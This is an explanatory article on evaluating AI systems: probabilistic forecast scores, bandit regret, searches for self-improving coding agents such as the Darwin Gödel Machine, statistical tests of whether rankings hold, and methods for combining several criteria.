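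A ratio below 1 means the ensemble has too little spread, and a ratio above 1 means it has too much. For the storm, the ratio is 1 for the ±1 forecast, 0 for the constant forecast and 3 for the ±3 forecast. Wessel and colleagues found ratios of 0.65 to 0.7 for the uncorrected physics-based ensemble at short lead times. Sonny-ENS averaged 0.99. AIFS ENS had too much spread for some variables high in the atmosphere. Lang and Magnusson think this is because it uses starting perturbations designed for a model with larger errors.

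A forecast can have a ratio of 1 without being good. Suppose a second forecaster predicts each day which side the storm will pass and is right 90% of the time. A forecast that puts 90% on that side has a spread of 0.6 and a typical error of 0.6, so its ratio is 1, the same as the even split's, but its CRPS averages 0.18 compared with 0.5. The CRPS is therefore the better basis for ranking forecasts, and the ratio is useful for checking their spread.

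The ratio can also be 1 on average if the ensemble is too wide on some days and too narrow on others. Evaluators can detect this by grouping forecasts by their spread and comparing spread with error in each group. If errors are larger on days with more spread, the variation is structured, and users can tell in advance which forecasts to trust less. When Wessel and colleagues did this, they found that spread matched error well in the AI ensembles, except that GenCast was slightly overconfident when it predicted a large spread.

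Cheon studied the source of the spread in Sonny-ENS, whose networks vary their forecasts by randomly switching off some of their connections. This initially affects forecasts mostly in the tropics, but over the next three days the spread grows most along the storm tracks, where small disturbances in the real atmosphere also grow fastest. The map of this growth correlated at 0.91 with a standard measure of atmospheric instability, although the training did not specify that pattern. Random switching can therefore produce structured variation if the model has learned how errors grow.

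### How many forecasts it takes

Each forecast has only one outcome, which can't show whether a probability of 30% was right. On any one day, "always +1" has an even chance of beating the correct storm forecast, because it scores either 0 or 2 while the correct forecast always scores 0.5. Over ten independent days, its chance of a better average score falls to 5.5%, and over 100 days to less than one in a million.

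Real competitors score much closer together than these two, so evaluators need more cases to tell them apart. Cheon used 700 starting times for the 2022 test. Forecasts for neighbouring days and places provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts, as with the related prompts in the Santander study.

### Patterns across several variables

The CRPS scores one quantity at a time, so it can miss mistakes in how quantities depend on each other. Suppose a storm will flood either the north or the south of a region, with equal chance, but never both. One forecast says this, while a second gives each area an independent 50% chance, which implies a 25% chance that both flood and a 25% chance that neither does. Each area's CRPS is 0.25 under both forecasts, but an emergency service deciding how many crews to hire needs the first forecast.

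The energy score replaces the distances in the CRPS with distances between whole sets of values. With a flood coded as 1 and no flood as 0, the correct forecast scores 0.354 and the independent one 0.427. An evaluator can also apply the CRPS to the total the user cares about. The number of flooded areas is always one, so the correct forecast scores 0 and the independent one 0.125. *Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing* (2026) describes a third option, the variogram score, which uses differences between places and is more sensitive than the energy score to wrong correlations.

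Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel (2025), in *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model*, show that a point-by-point score can completely miss errors in spatial structure. They forecast sine waves whose position was random, and the point-by-point CRPS was the same whether or not the forecasts had the right wavelength. Scoring large and small scales separately identified the right wavelength. They then trained one version of ECMWF's AI model with the point-by-point score and another with the multi-scale score. The two had nearly identical CRPS results, but the first had too much small-scale variation. ECMWF adopted the multi-scale method for the version of AIFS ENS that became operational in May 2026.

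FGN was trained only on single locations but still produced good joint patterns, with a CRPS for regional averages 8.7% better than GenCast's. Alet and colleagues think this is because just 32 random numbers drive the variation across the whole map, which makes it hard for places to vary independently. They add that training on single locations doesn't guarantee this result, so it's worth testing each time.

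### Which AI evaluations can use these scores

An evaluation can use the same scores if the system produces probabilities or repeated forecasts of the same quantity, the outcome later becomes known, and there are many cases. Electricity prices, sales, delivery times and the cost of an agent's next task all qualify. *Assessing the Performance-Efficiency Trade-off of Foundation Models in Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) uses both the CRPS and the energy score. For yes-or-no questions, such as whether a program will pass its tests, the CRPS becomes the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no).

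Teams of language models that forecast numbers would benefit from the spread check. Suppose three models' errors average zero, with equal variance and a pairwise correlation of 0.8. Their spread–skill ratio would be about 0.55, so a user who treated their disagreement as the full uncertainty would be badly overconfident.

Proper scores only partly suit questions with a fixed correct answer. They can test whether a model's confidence is justified, but they give almost no credit for a correct answer that appears once in a hundred attempts. That answer may be very useful to a user with a reliable checker, and for that user pass@k is the better criterion.

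This scoring doesn't work for essays, designs and gift ideas, because no later event shows which output was right. The Santander bank reports have the same problem. Without real outcomes, the study's Jensen gap doesn't penalise excess spread. The researchers could instead have each architecture estimate the probability that a real bank will fall below its capital requirement within a year, then compute the Brier score when the year is over. They would need many banks, since few fall below the requirement in a given year. They would also have to use future outcomes, or past ones that the language models could not have learned about in training.

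## Compare systems that will be improved later

Proper scores measure a system as it is now. Many developers care more about how good it will be after they rewrite its prompts, add a memory or a router, or let it edit its own code. De la Chica and colleagues suggest that variation under stress is a sign of that potential, though no system in their study learned from its variation.

Suppose A scores 0.70 today and gains 0.01 with each round of improvement, while B scores 0.65 and gains 0.03. B overtakes A in the third round, with 0.74 against 0.73. B is the better choice for someone who will deploy the system after five rounds. For someone who uses the system from today, B's lower early scores also matter. The scores from today through the fifth round add up to 4.35 for each system, so B's total is higher only from the sixth round on.

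Nobody knows these rates of improvement in advance. An evaluator therefore needs something measurable today that predicts them, and variation is one candidate.

### Why variation might predict gains

Many improvement methods produce several changed versions of a system, score them, and keep the best. As with repeated outputs, this helps only if the versions differ in quality. For normally distributed quality and independent noise, keeping the best of k versions raises true quality on average by

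real gain = cₖ × variance of true quality / standard deviation of measured scores

where cₖ is the same factor as for the best of k outputs. Suppose true quality varies between versions with a standard deviation of 0.03 and measurement noise adds 0.04, so measured scores have a standard deviation of 0.05. Keeping the best of ten appears to gain 0.077 but really gains 0.028. If the noise doubles to 0.08, the apparent gain rises to 0.131 and the real gain falls to 0.016. Ranking by raw spread would again favor the noisier system.

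The formula covers only one round. It doesn't show whether the next versions will vary as much as the current ones, or whether today's best version is a good starting point for further changes.

### Two kinds of regret

Choosing which version to develop is similar to a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines. Someone faces several options, called arms, with unknown average payoffs. In each round they try one arm and see a random payoff, and after n rounds they recommend one. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, compare two ways of judging how well they did:

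cumulative regret = sum over all rounds of (best arm's average − average of the arm tried)

simple regret = best arm's average − average of the arm recommended

In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, every patient who gets a worse treatment matters, so doctors should keep cumulative regret low. A company testing face creams before a launch cares only about the cream it will sell, so it should keep simple regret low.

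Suppose three versions of an agent succeed on 60%, 50% and 30% of tasks, and a developer has 300 trials. Trying each version 100 times gives a cumulative regret of 100 × 0.1 + 100 × 0.3 = 40 successes. Splitting the trials 260, 30 and 10 gives only 6. But with that split, the 50% version has about a 15% chance of looking better than the 60% version, compared with 8% under the equal split. (A real strategy doesn't know at the start which version deserves the most trials, but if it seeks rewards it tends towards a similar imbalance.)

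Bubeck and colleagues prove that this conflict is general. Suppose a strategy guarantees that its expected cumulative regret stays below a constant times some function ε(n), whatever the arms' success rates. Take any three or more arms that pay 0 or 1, with success rates that are all different and below 100%. Then there is a constant D, and some order of the arms, for which

expected simple regret ≥ (Δ/2) × e^(−D × ε(n))

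where Δ is the gap between the two best arms. The smaller the guaranteed cumulative regret, the larger this lower bound on simple regret. (The order matters because a strategy that always recommends the first arm has no regret if the best arm happens to be first.)

Under the strategies that best limit cumulative regret, it grows only as fast as the logarithm of n, the number of rounds. The lower bound on simple regret then shrinks like a power of n, so doubling n only divides the bound by a fixed factor. If a strategy tries all arms equally often, cumulative regret can grow in proportion to n, but simple regret falls exponentially.

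This is because low cumulative regret requires giving up quickly on arms that look bad. Suppose the best arm succeeds 60% of the time but fails on its first five tries, which happens with probability 0.4⁵, or about 1%. A strategy with a strong regret guarantee can't keep trying it much longer, because the arm might be worthless, and then every further try would add regret. If each arm gets 100 tries regardless of its results, the chance that the best one fails every time is 0.4¹⁰⁰, which is practically zero. The proof uses the case where the best and worst arms have both returned only zeros, so no strategy can tell them apart.

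This result applies to long runs. Bubeck and colleagues show, in theory and in simulations, that strategies built for low cumulative regret can give better recommendations when the number of rounds, n, is small or moderate. With 100 arms and 200 rounds, for example, equal exploration allows only two tries per arm, and a reward-seeking strategy can do better by concentrating on the promising ones. Searches for better AI agents are often this short, and they also differ from the bandit problem because developing one version creates new ones. The theorem is therefore a reason to treat high scores during a search as weak evidence of a good final system, but it doesn't show that developers should explore equally.

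### Agents that rewrite their own code

A coding agent uses tools to read, edit and run code. Those tools and the agent's instructions are also code, so the agent can edit them while the underlying model stays fixed. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (DGM; Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to search for better agents. DGM is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help, but it tests changes instead of requiring a proof.

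The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) begins with one simple agent. In each of 80 rounds, it picks an agent from an archive. That agent studies its own failures, proposes a change and edits its own code. DGM tests the new agent on coding tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Agents with high scores and few offspring are more likely to be picked, but every agent in the archive has some chance.

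The researchers compared the full method with three reduced versions on SWE-bench, which consists of problems from real software projects, and on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Greedy: always modify the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
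| No open-ended exploration: always modify the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |

The fall from 50% to 23% overstates the value of exploring weaker agents, because a search without an archive also can't go back after a bad change. The greedy version is a fairer comparison, and the full method beats it by 10.3 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot. The history of the best SWE-bench agent also suggests that exploring weaker agents helps. Its ancestors at rounds 4 and 56 each scored lower than their own parents, and a greedy search would not have built on either.

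The evidence is limited. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, note that each of the 50 Polyglot tasks is worth two points, so the full method leads the greedy version by four tasks. Three runs of the full method on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its 38% wasn't a lucky result. Zhang and colleagues report no repeat runs for the greedy version, or for SWE-bench, where a single run takes about two weeks.

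### Benchmark scores and descendants' scores

DGM assumes that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (HGM). For every agent in a finished search, they correlated a prediction with the best score that any of the agent's descendants had reached.

For DGM and for SICA, an earlier method that always modifies the best agent so far, the prediction was the agent's own benchmark score. For HGM it was a lineage score, the success rate of an agent and all its descendants taken together:

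lineage score = tasks solved across the lineage / tasks attempted across the lineage

Suppose one agent solves 12 of 20 tasks and its descendants solve 10 of 40, while a second agent solves 9 of 20 and its descendants solve 27 of 40. The first agent has the better benchmark score, 60% against 45%. But HGM would usually develop the second agent further, because its lineage score, which combines its own results with its descendants', is 60% against the first agent's 37%.

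| Predictor | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score (SICA) | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Benchmark score (DGM) | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Lineage score (HGM) | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

(The weighted correlations give more weight to predictions based on more test results.)

An agent's own score therefore only weakly predicts its descendants' best score. A correlation between 0.27 and 0.44 accounts for 8% to 20% of the variance. Measurement noise probably explains some of this weakness, since it lowers any correlation. If noise makes up half the variance in benchmark scores, a true correlation of 0.6 would be measured as about 0.42.

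The advantage of the lineage score is harder to judge. SICA and DGM use the same kind of predictor but have different correlations, so the correlations seem to come from separate searches, each with its own agents. On SWE-bench, the lineage score's unweighted correlation is only 0.07 higher than SICA's. The target also favors agents with many descendants, because the best of many noisy scores tends to be high even if no descendant is really better.

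Wang and colleagues left out the agent's own results and the branch containing its best descendant when they computed the lineage score for this test, to avoid predicting a score from itself. Because the prediction comes entirely from other descendants, an evaluator must use part of the improvement budget to create some before the prediction is available. The study didn't test whether variation in an agent's outputs predicts anything about its descendants.

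### What made the search better

Wang and colleagues then ran the three methods from the same starting agent, with up to 800 task evaluations each.

| Method | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | Did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

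HGM's lead over DGM is about two tasks on each benchmark, and the table gives one score per method without error bars. A larger run with 8,000 evaluations gives better evidence that HGM produces real improvement, though not that it beats DGM. The agent found in that run solved 40.1% of tasks from another benchmark that was not used in the search, up from 34.8% for the starting agent.

Even if HGM's lead is real, it may not come from the lineage score, because HGM also tests agents differently. DGM tests each new agent on a batch of tasks, while HGM tests one agent on one task at a time and can stop testing a poor one early. HGM also decides at each step whether to create a new agent or test an existing one, and it runs these jobs in parallel as processors become free, which probably explains much of the time saved. To isolate the lineage score's effect, researchers would have to keep the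 testing and scheduling rules the same and change only the rule for picking parents.

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* reports experiments in which a search method's performance depended on which operations agents could use to change a solution. A ranking of search methods may therefore not hold for agents that make other kinds of edits.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to control some of these differences. Every method had the same total budget, every edit used the same amount of it, and the researchers repeated the comparison with many random seeds. They also included a setting in which their new kinds of edit had no advantage. A simulation like this can separate the causes, but it can't show how large the advantage would be in real agents, because the researchers choose its size.

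Their method, which builds on HGM, also lets an agent learn from several failures at once or from another agent's attempt at the same task. It raised an open model's score on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3% without changing the model. Gains that large can easily reverse a ranking of the starting systems. They also leave little room on the benchmark to tell improved systems apart, so comparing those systems may require harder tasks than comparing the originals.

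### Novelty search and stored behaviours

Researchers in evolutionary computing met the same problem before language-model agents existed. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) evolved controllers for simulated robots in a maze where the direct route to the goal led to a dead end. Rewarding robots for finishing close to the goal filled the population with robots stuck behind a wall. Novelty search ignored the goal and rewarded each robot for finishing far from where earlier robots had finished. It solved the hard maze in 39 of 40 runs, while rewarding closeness solved it in 3 of 40.

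Novelty worked partly because the walls limited where a robot could go, so trying new places eventually led to the goal. When Lehman and Stanley removed part of the outer wall, robots could find endless new places outside, and both methods nearly always failed. An AI agent can behave in an enormous number of new ways, most of them useless. DGM therefore favours agents with both high scores and few offspring.

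Variety can also help a system recover after conditions change. In *Robots That Can Adapt Like Animals* (2015), Cully, Clune and colleagues had a computer search for many ways for a six-legged robot to walk. It sorted the gaits by how much each leg touched the ground and kept the fastest of each kind, about 13,000 in all. When the researchers damaged or removed a leg, the robot tried a promising gait, updated its speed estimates for similar gaits, and tried another. It usually found a working gait within two minutes.

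This is good evidence that stored variety can make later adaptation faster, but the robot had advantages that a language-model system lacks if its answers merely become more erratic under stress. Each stored gait was the best of its type, the robot could use the sorting to infer which others would probably behave similarly, and it could test its choices.

### Variety of ideas in research agents

Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues tested variety more directly in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (2025). They studied agents that build machine-learning models for MLE-bench, a set of 75 past competitions from the website Kaggle. An agent begins with up to five ideas, then implements and refines them. The researchers measured variety as the entropy of the model types the agent planned to train.

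Across 11,000 runs, agents with more varied ideas won more medals. Agents built on the three strongest language models planned an average of 3.5 types of model in their first five ideas, compared with 2.8 for the other agents. But stronger language models may be better at both having ideas and carrying them out, so this correlation can't show that variety helps.

The researchers therefore ran an experiment with one language model, DeepSeek R1, on 22 competitions with ten seeds each. They changed the instructions so that the agent would propose similar ideas. The share of tasks on which it planned at most two types of model rose from 40% to 70%. The share of attempts that won a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points with one search method and 8.4 with the other.

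About half of that fall came from just two competitions, both about converting written text into its spoken form. The agents with less variety repeatedly tried to use the same model, T5, and ran out of time. The usual agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other approaches to try. If an agent can't implement an approach 10% of the time, five versions of that approach may all fail together 10% of the time, while three unrelated approaches all fail only 0.1% of the time.

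Much of the benefit therefore seems to be protection against failed implementations, and it might shrink as agents get better at coding. Audran-Reiss and colleagues think variety could still help agents explore more of the possible solutions, but their experiment can't separate the two effects. The new instructions also dropped a request for increasingly complex ideas, which may have lowered the scores independently of variety.

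Other benchmarks give mixed support. *FML-bench* (2025) reports that, among agents using the same language model, those that explored more widely tended to do better. However, it compared only three agents, which also differed in other ways. In *MLRC-Bench* (2025), giving agents extra ideas from people or AI did not consistently improve their results.

### Selection effects and missing repeats

An improvement loop can report progress even if nothing improves. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) calculates what happens when a loop scores 99 useless changes and accepts each one that beats the current best score. If the errors are independent, on average the loop accepts 4.2 changes and reports a gain of 2.51 standard deviations of the noise. With 60 tasks, half of them solved, that would be about 16 percentage points. Real loops usually test every version on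 the same tasks, which makes the errors similar and the false gain smaller.

DGM's results on Polyglot may partly reflect this effect. Its score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, a gain almost a third smaller. The starting scores were nearly the same, which suggests that the 50 tasks weren't unusually easy and that the search partly overfitted to them.

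Chen and colleagues also examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Only 60% evaluated the result on tasks that played no part in choosing it, and 22% repeated the whole process at least twice and checked the results independently. The true shares may be lower, because an AI assistant did most of the first reading, and in a sample that people checked, the shares were 45% and 14%.

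Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improvement method, only four compared the old and new methods from identical starting points with equal budgets. If the starting points differ, a good result may only mean that the system was easy to improve. Suppose both methods add 0.1 to one system and 0.8 to another. If developers test the old method on the first system and the new one on the second, the new method appears better by 0.7 even though the two are equally good.

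In one of the four studies, developers made two copies of the same system and improved one with the original method and the other with an updated method, using the same budget for each. The first copy gained 4.9 points and the second gained 7.2. AIDE² is a system that improves AI research agents, and its developers call their own comparison of improvement methods inconclusive. Their paper, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), also compares the human-designed version of their agent with six others on 18 research tasks. The gaps between the leading agents were small compared with the standard error over three seeds.

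### The equal-budget adaptation test

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by improving every candidate under the same conditions and scoring the results.

1. Set one budget for everything, including failed changes and the tests used to choose between versions. If the budget is a number of model calls, an ensemble that needs four calls per answer gets a quarter as many practice tasks as a single agent.
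2. Start every system from the same point, with the same language model and tools, an empty memory and no earlier tuning. Use the same improvement method for all of them. To compare improvement methods instead, apply each one to identical copies of a single system.
3. Divide the tasks into three groups: one for measuring quality and variation at the start, one for improvement, and one for the final score. Keep related tasks in the same group.
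4. Add two controls. One spends the same budget on extra attempts by the unimproved system. The other runs the improvement loop with shuffled feedback, which shows how much apparent gain comes from selection alone.
5. Repeat the whole process with several seeds. Rescoring one finished system many times doesn't show whether a second run would have produced one as good.
6. Score the results on the held-out tasks at several budgets, since the ranking after ten rounds may differ from the ranking after 100.

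The number of runs needed depends on how much the results vary between them. With a standard deviation of 2.3 points, as in DGM's Polyglot runs, three runs of each system give a standard error of 1.9 points for the difference. A five-point lead then falls just short of statistical significance, because the threshold is stricter with so few runs. With five runs of each system, the same lead would be significant.

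The same data can show whether variation predicts later success. The evaluator fits

final score = a + b × starting quality + c × starting structured variation

across the systems. If c is clearly above zero, variation adds information that average quality doesn't provide. Simply correlating variation with the gain from start to finish can mislead. A few unlucky failures at the start lower a system's average, widen its spread and make its later gain look larger, so variation would seem to predict improvement even if it didn't.

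This analysis needs many more systems than the five in the Santander study. An evaluator needs about 85 systems to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, which is similar to the weaker correlations between benchmark scores and descendants' scores. The systems could be variants of a few designs, with different prompts, tools or numbers of agents, but variants of one design provide less independent evidence than separate designs.

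Someone choosing between two or three systems can't run a study of that size. They could give each one a small share of the improvement budget, score the results on fresh tasks, and spend the rest on the leader. HGM's correlations suggest that early results from a system's descendants are a better guide than its starting score, although a system that improves slowly at first could still be dropped too early. Keeping two systems for a second round reduces that risk.

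## Decide on a ranking and report it

An evaluator may now have several rankings of the same systems, some of which conflict. Some of these conflicts would disappear with new tasks or another random seed, so it makes sense to check whether they persist before choosing a system.

### Testing an inversion

Suppose system P leads Q by 0.04 on average quality, while Q leads P by 0.08 on the best of eight outputs. The evidence for an inversion is good only if both differences are clearly different from zero. A paired bootstrap can check this:

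1. Draw tasks at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original test. Keep all the runs of a task together, and draw related tasks as a group.
2. Use the same draw for every system. Recompute P's score minus Q's on both criteria.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the values for each difference is its confidence interval.
4. Claim an inversion only if one interval lies entirely above zero and the other entirely below.

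Resampling the runs within each task as well can distort a best-of-eight score, because eight draws with replacement from eight runs miss the best run about a third of the time.

The two-interval test removes many apparent inversions. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) compares how well pairs of language models judge their own confidence, before and after a correction for differences in accuracy. On one measure of calibration, the correction reversed the order in 86 of 120 comparisons, but only 31 of those reversals passed the test. On the Brier score, 45 of 84 reversals passed. The reversals that failed may still be real, but there isn't enough data to confirm them.

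Neighbours on a leaderboard are often just as hard to separate. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), a study of code evaluation, Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 86.7% and o4-mini second with 86.1%. But Gemini was first in only 57% of the resamples, and only three of the 15 neighbouring pairs were clearly different.

Comparing many systems also increases the chance of finding a false difference. *What Comes Next?* (2026) ranks 32 configurations (496 pairs) and uses Holm's correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/496, the next with 0.05/495, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The leader beat the runner-up in 89% of resamples, but the interval for its lead of 0.020 ran from −0.011 to 0.050, which includes zero.

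*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) explains how to turn such tests into a range of possible ranks. In a group of ten systems, if two are significantly better than a given system and five are significantly worse, that system ranks somewhere from third to fifth. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) groups systems with overlapping ranges into tiers, which is more honest than giving each its own rank.

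### How many runs and how many systems

One run per system is rarely enough for small differences. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a benchmark of 500 software problems. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference on a fixed set of tasks, a rule of thumb is

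runs per system ≈ 16 × (standard deviation between runs / difference)²

With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, this gives nine runs for a two-point difference and 36 for a one-point difference. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) quotes the same two figures from a power analysis of these 500 problems. A significance test on one run of each method can't replace the repeats, because it can correctly describe those two runs without showing that the methods differ (*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 2026).

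Some systems' results vary much less from run to run. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted the same 50 computer tasks with five different seeds. It fully solved 42 tasks every time and two tasks four times, and it never fully solved the other six. More runs would add little here, but more tasks would help, because a success rate measured on 50 tasks has a standard error of about five percentage points.

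Showing that quality and variation conflict in general, rather than for one pair of systems, requires a rank correlation across many systems. With only a few, even a perfect reversal can easily happen by chance.

| Systems | Chance of identical or exactly reversed orders | Smallest correlation significant at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | None |
| 4 | 8.3% | None |
| 5 | 1.7% | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.3% | 0.89 |
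| 8 | 0.005% | 0.74 |
| 10 | Under 0.001% | 0.65 |
| 20 | Practically zero | 0.45 |

(The correlations can be positive or negative.)

The Santander study compared five systems, so its correlation of −0.7 between the gap and stressed quality is not significant. It would have been significant if two nearly tied pairs had each ranked in the opposite order.

### Rankings that flip with settings and seeds

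The evaluator's choices can also reverse a ranking. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, May 2026) compared three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on five benchmarks of truthfulness, bias and similar qualities. It varied the prompt template, the temperature, the number of worked examples in the prompt, and the scoring method, which gave 48 combinations of settings for four of the benchmarks and 12 for the fifth, CrowS-Pairs.

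For each benchmark, the table shows the least stable pair of models, which is the pair with the most combinations that went against its more common order. The last column leaves out step-by-step prompts and the highest temperature, 0.7, which are less standard for these benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Combinations against the more common order | Orders of the three models seen (of 6) | Standard settings only |
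|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 47.9% | 5 | 40.7% |
| BBQ | 43.8% | 4 | 40.7% |
| ToxiGen | 35.4% | 5 | 44.4% |
| XSTest | 29.2% | 6 | 33.3% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 25.0% | 3 | 0% |

On XSTest, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, an evaluator could produce any of the six possible orders of the three models by choosing the settings. One of the six appeared only when the settings included a temperature of 0.7.

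These figures count every reversal equally, whether the lead is one question or fifty. Some reversals come from mixing scoring methods that measure different things. On TruthfulQA, the order never changed when Li and colleagues scored models by the probabilities they assigned to fixed answers, but when the scores were based on text the models wrote, up to 36% of combinations went against the more common order. An evaluator should therefore fix the settings that users will have, vary the rest, and report how often the order changes.

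Random seeds matter most to someone who trains models. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) trained networks for image classification and time series forecasting in 186 experiments, with 100 seeds each. On one forecasting task, the models TSMixer and NLinear had almost the same best average error, at 0.3919 and 0.3922. But TSMixer's errors varied much more across seeds, with a range of 0.0041 compared with 0.0008 for NLinear.

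Average error correlated moderately with range in forecasting (0.42) but not significantly in image classification (0.21). Even the forecasting correlation is a weak guide for choosing a model because it pools different datasets, and a harder dataset may produce both larger errors and a wider range with any model.

Coakley and Gundersen also counted unusually bad runs, those far outside the middle half of the results. Forecasting models had 2.8 per 100 runs and image models 1.0, while a normal distribution would give about 0.35. At the forecasting rate, five runs have only a 13% chance of including a bad one, and a 95% chance requires about 100 runs. A user who cares about rare failures therefore can't rely on a standard deviation from a few runs.

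### Three systems to choose from

Suppose the differences hold up, and an evaluator has these scores for three systems, each averaged over many tasks with eight outputs per task.

| System | Mean | Best of eight | Worst of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Q | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| R | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.60 |

P is the best choice for someone who uses a single output without selecting among several, and Q is best for someone with a reliable selector. R is never the best choice at the same price, because P beats it on all three scores.

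Q is ahead of P only if the selector captures more than one third of the distance between each system's mean and best output. If it captures a share s of that distance, Q scores 0.76 + 0.16s and P scores 0.80 + 0.04s.

### Ways to combine the criteria

One option is to set a minimum standard and rank only the systems that meet it. A floor of 0.70 on the worst of eight rules out Q and R and leaves P. This method suits failures that no gain elsewhere can make up for, and whether a system passes doesn't depend on which others are tested. But a tiny difference in score can decide whether a system is ranked, and so can the choice of floor. A floor of 0.76 would rule out P too. If a system scores close to the floor, the evaluator should check that its whole confidence interval lies above it.

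The choice of floor should also depend on how bad outputs cause harm. P's 0.75 is an average over tasks, so some of its outputs may still score below 0.70. If every bad output does damage, the evaluator should instead limit the share of outputs that score below 0.70. If a reliable selector discards bad outputs before anyone uses them, a floor on the worst of eight rules out Q unnecessarily.

A weighted sum gives a complete ranking and accounts for the size of each difference. It works best when the weights come from actual use. If a company uses one output on 70% of its tasks and the best of eight on 30%, P scores 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.84 = 0.812 and Q scores 0.808. Q ranks higher when more than a third of the tasks use the best of eight.

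Without such a basis, the weights are a matter of opinion and can hide a serious weakness. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) raises the question of whether a high score on one criterion should make up for a low score on another. A weighted sum allows this. With weights of 0.2 on the mean, 0.7 on the best output and 0.1 on the worst, Q would still beat P even if Q's worst output fell from 0.55 to 0.30.

Rescaling the scores can also make the ranking of two systems depend on which others are tested. Evaluators often set the lowest score on each criterion to 0 and the highest to 1, so that they can add criteria with different units. With the company's weights, P then scores 0.73 and Q 0.53. Now suppose a fourth system is added, with a mean of 0.50 and a best of eight of 0.83. P still scores 0.73, but Q rises to 0.91 and ranks first, although neither has changed and nobody would choose the fourth system.

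Zhang and Hardt (2024) study this kind of instability in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. In one of their examples, two of three models tie across nine tasks, each winning ten of its 18 pairwise comparisons. Adding a fourth model breaks the tie, with one of the two winning 19 of 27 comparisons and the other 16, even though their order relative to each other has not changed on any task. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1950 implies that no method based only on rankings can always avoid such effects and also meet a few other basic conditions.

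They also tested benchmarks that average scores. They replaced some of the correct answers in each task with random ones, which shrinks the gaps between models on that task but should keep their order. Then they searched for the mix of changes that altered the overall ranking most. This reversed 54% of all model pairs on OpenLLM, whose tasks ranked the models very differently, compared with 11% on GLUE and 12% on SuperGLUE, whose tasks mostly ranked them alike. Across the benchmarks, the correlation between disagreement among task rankings and instability of the overall ranking was 0.96.

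This search looked for the worst case and could leave as little as 1% of a task's answers intact, so ordinary changes would have less effect. Shrinking the gaps on a task also has the same effect as giving it less weight, so the result shows how much a ranking can depend on its weights when the criteria disagree. The disagreement is extreme when quality and variation rank systems in opposite orders, so a combined score is least reliable then, although that is also when people most want one. This is less of a problem for someone who knows the right weights, because different weights would then mean a different use.

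An evaluator can also keep the criteria separate and report the Pareto front, the systems that no other beats on every criterion. Here those are P and Q. The front needs no weights and safely removes R, but it doesn't choose between P and Q. It also grows quickly as criteria are added. If ten systems have unrelated scores, about three are on the front with two criteria and about five with three. Noise can put more systems on it. If R's best of eight were 0.85 instead of 0.83, R would join the front, although no weighted sum would pick it.

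In *Towards Better Open-Ended Text Generation*, Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2024) scored texts from 354 generation methods, each a combination of a model and its settings, on coherence, diversity and predictability. Very few methods clearly beat another on all three. A statistical model based on pairwise wins still produced a complete ranking, but when they compared its top four methods using an analysis that doesn't have to pick a winner, the best-supported result was that none of the four beat another.

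Garces Arias and colleagues also built a single weighted score, with weights tuned to match human ratings. It allows direct comparisons and penalises extreme values, such as very repetitive text, but it can hide trade-offs and may not suit other kinds of text. On the same data, a version of Mistral came first under the pairwise model and a version of Falcon came first under the weighted score. They advise evaluators to decide beforehand whether they need to know how large the differences are or only the order, and whether they would accept "neither is better" as an answer.

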